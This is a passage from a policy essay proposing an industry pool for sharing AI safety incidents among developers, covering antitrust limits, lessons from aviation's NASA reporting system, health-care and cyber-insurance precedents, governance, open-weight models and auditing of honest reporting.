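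B, C and D don't discuss these decisions with each other. D may lose customers to B during that week, which rewards B for fixing the problem faster. If all three had agreed to turn off browsing until everyone had a fix, B would have had less reason to hurry.

Suppose that a year later the pool has 34 reports of similar attacks. It can publish how many caused harm and which safeguards failed most often. To calculate failure rates without collecting usage figures, it could ask each developer to divide its incidents by its usage and send only the result. The pool would have to set common definitions first.

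### What must stay out

| | Allowed | Never allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the pool | Attack methods, failed safeguards, causes, harm in broad categories, test methods, results on released models | Prices, costs, customers, release dates, training plans |
| Leaving the pool | Warnings, tests, possible fixes, statistics | A recommended release decision, or a forecast of members' next models |

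Most of the first row follows existing law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* notes that the federal law on joint research generally does not protect exchanges about costs, sales, profits, prices and marketing unless the project reasonably needs them. A warning service never needs such exchanges, so a complete ban would not hinder it. Training plans belong on the list because a developer that knows when a competitor's next training run will end can guess when the competitor's next product will arrive.

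Test results on unreleased models are the hardest to share. If a developer discovers before release that its model can help design a virus, others may need to know quickly, even if the warning reveals that a new product may be coming. The pool could send out the test that exposed the problem without the model's score, so that other developers could run the test on their own models. Some recipients would still guess whose model it was, because there are so few frontier developers. That seems acceptable when the danger is serious, but not for routine results, which can wait until the model is public.

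A recommended release decision would be the pool's equivalent of a bureau's final rate. Analysts could tell members that an attack works on agents that browse the web, but not that members should hold back such agents until June. Even severity ratings would need care. If every developer had a standing policy to stop a release whenever the pool issued a "red" warning, the analysts would in effect be setting release dates, much as ISO's loss costs change the prices of insurers that adjust to them automatically. Ratings should therefore describe the likely harm and not the response, and the pool should never collect members' policies on how they use the ratings.

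This restriction has a drawback, since the analysts might be the first to see that several companies' models were too dangerous to release. In that case, they should be able to tell a public official who has the power to order a delay.

### The withdrawn health-care tests

Anyone who drafts rules for a data pool is likely to start from a set of numbers that the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission gave hospitals and doctors in the 1990s. The agencies said that, except in extraordinary circumstances, they would not challenge a written survey of prices or wages that met these conditions:

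- A third party, such as a university or a trade association, managed the survey.
- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each statistic.
- No provider's data made up more than 25% of a statistic.
- Nobody could work out a particular provider's prices or wages from the results.

The conditions make a survey hard to use for collusion. If only two hospitals contributed to an average, each could use its own price to work out the other's. If five contributed but one accounted for 90% of the data, the average would be close to that hospital's own price. The minimum age for the data keeps hospitals from using the survey to match each other's price cuts immediately.

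The Justice Department withdrew the statement in 2023, calling it "overly permissive" about information sharing, and said it would judge cases individually. According to the American Action Forum, a think tank, Mekki, a department official, said the safety zones dated from a time when companies shared information "in manila envelopes and through fax machines". The FTC and the Justice Department have asked the public whether new guidelines should cover information and data sharing, so similar numerical thresholds could return.

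AI developers would struggle to meet the 25% limit. Three providers share more than 80% of business deployments, an average of more than 26% each, so the largest must exceed the limit. Any statistic weighted by deployments would break the rule, however many small developers joined.

A pool could avoid this by giving every developer equal weight, so each of five developers would count for 20%. But the result might mislead customers. Suppose the largest developer has 40% of the market and its agents fail once in 10,000 tasks, while the other four developers' agents fail six times in 10,000. Customers would experience an average of four failures per 10,000 tasks, but the equally weighted figure would be five.

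The age limit is a worse fit. In the example, A's warning reached its competitors in a day. If the pool had held it for three months, attackers could have used the same trick on B's customers in the meantime, and the developers might have replaced the affected models before the warning arrived. Averaging doesn't work for warnings either, because engineers need the details of each attack to fix the flaw it exploits.

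A survey could also meet the numerical thresholds and still be harmful. Suppose five developers told a consultant in January when they planned to release their next models, and the consultant published the average date in May. The survey would have a third-party manager, five equal contributors and data more than three months old, yet it would help the developers coordinate their releases. The agencies didn't rely on the thresholds alone, since their statement also warned that exchanging future prices was very likely to be anticompetitive.

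For AI, limits on what the data contain and how companies may use them would work better. The 2015 cybersecurity law does this, and its exemption sets no minimum age for the data or minimum number of contributors. A pool could still apply the stricter rules to its statistics by requiring at least five contributors and weighting them equally. When fewer than five had reported, it could publish a short description instead.

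### What aviation learned from a near miss

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for passing such details to other airlines.

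The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, responded by paying for a national reporting system and asking NASA to run it. NASA can't punish pilots or airlines, so they have less reason to fear it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in 1976 and takes reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and anyone else involved in flying.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes a process much like the one in the example. Two analysts read each report within five working days, and if it describes a hazard, they can send an alert to whoever can fix it. They remove everything that identifies the reporter, destroy the original and put the most useful reports in a public database. NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert, but in 2023 Los Angeles airport promised to paint a larger X in response to an alert about confusing markings. Another alert turned out to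 concern a controller's mistake, not a fault in the airport's procedures.

Pilots have a strong incentive to report. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and tells NASA within ten days, the FAA won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license. The pilot must have had a clean record for five years, and the promise doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity through the system.

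By April 2026 the system had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. It also contributed to a 1981 rule against distracting pilots during critical parts of a flight and to the development of collision-warning equipment. NASA admits that nobody can count the accidents the system prevented, but the evidence for its success is still good because the reports led to changes that other people can check.

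Only 23 of 800 American railroad companies joined a similar program, also run by NASA, and some left because they thought it didn't work, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers will be as willing to take part as airlines were, because competition discourages them from sharing and AI causes harm in many different industries. Confidentiality would also be harder to protect, because there are far fewer AI developers than pilots and a competitor might recognize one from a description of its product.

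### Hospitals and cyber insurers

Unlike pilots' immunity, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 addresses the fear that a victim's lawyer will use a report as evidence. The Act lets hospitals and doctors send accounts of errors and near misses to patient safety organizations, which study them and suggest improvements. Courts generally can't make a hospital hand over material it prepared for one of these organizations. But patients' lawyers can still get the ordinary medical records, so the hospital can't hide a mistake by reporting it.

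AI developers could benefit from the same distinction. The law would protect A's report to the pool, while the hospital could still demand the logs that show what A's agent did. This would need a new statute, separate from any antitrust exemption. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected their reports this way. The survey is from 2005 and recorded what doctors expected to do, so it doesn't show whether the Act made patients safer.

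CyberAcuView, which American cyber insurers set up in 2021, is closest to the insurance bureaus. Osental lists its seven founders in *Cyber consortium backed by insurers including AIG, Chubb and The Hartford*. Two of them had been at the center of earlier disputes, AIG over misreported premiums and The Hartford over the standard liability policy. According to Insurance Journal's *7 Major Cyber Insurers Form Company to Coordinate Cyber Analysis, Risk Mitigation* (2021), the founders own all of CyberAcuView, and six of them were among the ten largest cyber insurers. Other insurers could join only as associate members. The founders promised to run it under "strict antitrust review".

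CyberAcuView, which Trout and colleagues suggest as a model for AI incidents, shows that competing insurers can set up a pool once they see a common problem. But the announcements describe its plans rather than its results. Five years later, the Geneva Association (2026), an insurance think tank, was still recommending better data sharing. An AI pool should not copy CyberAcuView's ownership structure, because the largest companies would control data that their smaller competitors need.

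### Who should run the pool?

The Frontier Model Forum is the easiest choice because it already has six members, an agreement and working relationships with their engineers. But because those six companies support it, a developer outside the group might not trust it with an embarrassing report.

A regulator that demanded reports and punished companies for withholding them would discourage candor. Wei and Heim find that few reporting systems are designed both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable, because the two goals usually require opposite rules. They also warn that a regulator may prefer not to hear about problems that make it look bad.

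Trout and colleagues suggest a voluntary database at a non-regulatory government body, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This would be closest to the NASA approach, and the center already tests AI models. But a new administration could change the center's priorities, and developers would worry that their reports might influence how officials treated their next release.

A commercial data company would have the staff and software, and Verisk's example suggests outside ownership makes collusion less likely. But it would also want to sell as much data as possible, which is dangerous when the data include working attacks.

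An independent nonprofit seems the best compromise, and the Forum could create it by handing over its reporting work. The government center would receive the same warnings as developers but not the original reports. Developers could hold perhaps three of 14 board seats, as insurers did at ISO in 2005, and only the staff would decide when to send a warning. Developers should still help design the forms and definitions, since Wei and Heim attribute the aviation system's success partly to involving the industry early. The government should provide part of the money, as it does in aviation, so that no developer can get its way by threatening to stop paying.

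The pool should also be separate from any organization that sets safety standards. One expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought a standards organization might be an effective way to handle AI safety under current law. That may be right, but if the same organization also controlled the incident data, it could use the data to enforce its standard, much as ISO allegedly did with its liability forms.

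Before it begins, the nonprofit could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter and attach its rules and a few sample warnings. In the health-care statement, the agencies promised to answer such requests within 90 days of receiving all the information they needed. The rules should include the kind of internal controls that the Schiff-Banks bill requires.

### Small and open-weight developers

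The simplest rule is to admit only companies that contribute, which prevents developers from taking warnings and giving nothing back. But this rule could exclude a small developer that has few incidents to report and still uses the same vulnerable methods as everyone else, and its customers would suffer if it missed a warning.

A better rule would send urgent warnings to every developer that has a product at risk and can keep the warnings secret. Only companies that pass a security inspection would receive the working attacks. The inspection should cover only security, because a general test of "responsibility" would give large members an excuse to keep out a competitor. Fees would depend on a company's size. A developer that the pool turned away could appeal to someone outside the pool, as companies can under the Irish insurance database's commitments.

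Flaws are harder to fix in open-weight models. Developer B can fix its agent for every customer in an evening because the model runs on B's own computers. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't change the copies people have already downloaded. It also has to tell those users what is wrong, and attackers will read the announcement too.

The pool could give open-weight developers a short period, perhaps two weeks, to prepare a fix before anyone announces a flaw. It should shorten that period if attackers are already using the flaw, because secrecy no longer protects users. Some downloaded copies will stay vulnerable whatever the pool does, but it should still include open-weight developers, since they would otherwise learn of the flaw from its victims.

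### Checking that developers report honestly

Trout and colleagues doubt that any voluntary system will persuade developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputations. They conclude that governments will have to require some disclosure, and cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to avoid lawsuits. Laws in California, New York and Europe already require reports of the most serious incidents. The pool would mainly add the much larger number of failures that are not serious enough to be reported under those laws.

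Wei and Heim cite an estimate from medicine that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that rate, a developer with 12 serious incidents a year would have as many as 3,600 near misses. That is too many to review usefully, so the pool should collect only those that reveal a new kind of failure or one that probably affects other companies' models.

The pool should define reportable incidents precisely, because companies take advantage of loopholes. Some American states, for example, didn't require companies to report a data breach if the stolen data were encrypted. Wei and Heim describe a study that found companies didn't report breaches even when thieves had taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

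Auditors could then compare a developer's reports with its internal records. If the developer has left out 5% of the incidents it should have reported, an auditor who checks 60 of those incidents at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. This works only if the developer recorded the incidents, and Wei and Heim note that companies afraid of lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records.

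The pool should therefore accept reports directly from employees, as the aviation system does. An engineer could describe a failure that the company never recorded, and the analysts could ask the company about it without naming the engineer. In a study of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added details to another 7%. Employees at AI companies might be more hesitant to report, because few people may know about a failure and a manager could guess who reported it.

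The pool should not penalize a developer for reporting late or making an honest mistake. A developer that deliberately hides incidents should lose its advisory role and its access to the pool's statistics, and the pool should publish the auditor's finding. The developer should still receive urgent warnings, because withholding them would endanger its customers. Only regulators can grant immunity from government fines. They could copy the aviation rule by excusing accidental violations that a developer reports within ten days.

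### Public results and an end date

NASA publishes thousands of edited reports, but an AI pool should publish less, since even an edited report might help an attacker or identify the developer. The pool could release technical summaries once most developers had fixed the flaw, along with yearly figures on the number of reports and contributing companies and the time between a report and the resulting warning. It should also publish its rules, its membership and the minutes of its board meetings, with dangerous technical details removed, so that customers and competitors could look for signs of an anticompetitive agreement.

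The best measure of the pool's value would be how often a warning led another developer to find a flaw in its own system. Suppose the pool sends 40 warnings in a year to five developers each, and recipients find a real flaw in 30 of those 200 cases. That would be much stronger evidence of the pool's value than the number of reports it receives, which can rise because products have become more dangerous or companies have become more honest. Developers would report these findings only to the pool, which would publish the total.

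Any special legal protection for the pool should end after a fixed period unless Congress renews it, because a permanent law would keep protecting the pool even if it became useless or harmful. But a fixed term would leave companies unsure whether the protection will last. Trout and colleagues say that repeated lapses in the 2015 cybersecurity law created uncertainty throughout the organizations that share threat information, and that a federal plan for a similar AI center appears to have stalled.

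A seven-year term would suit both the pool and the Schiff-Banks bill, with an independent review in the fifth year. If Congress hasn't voted on renewal by the end of the term, the protection should continue for one more year, but only for warnings. Reports developers have already filed would stay protected permanently, because few companies would report a failure in the sixth year if a lawyer could use the report against them in the eighth.
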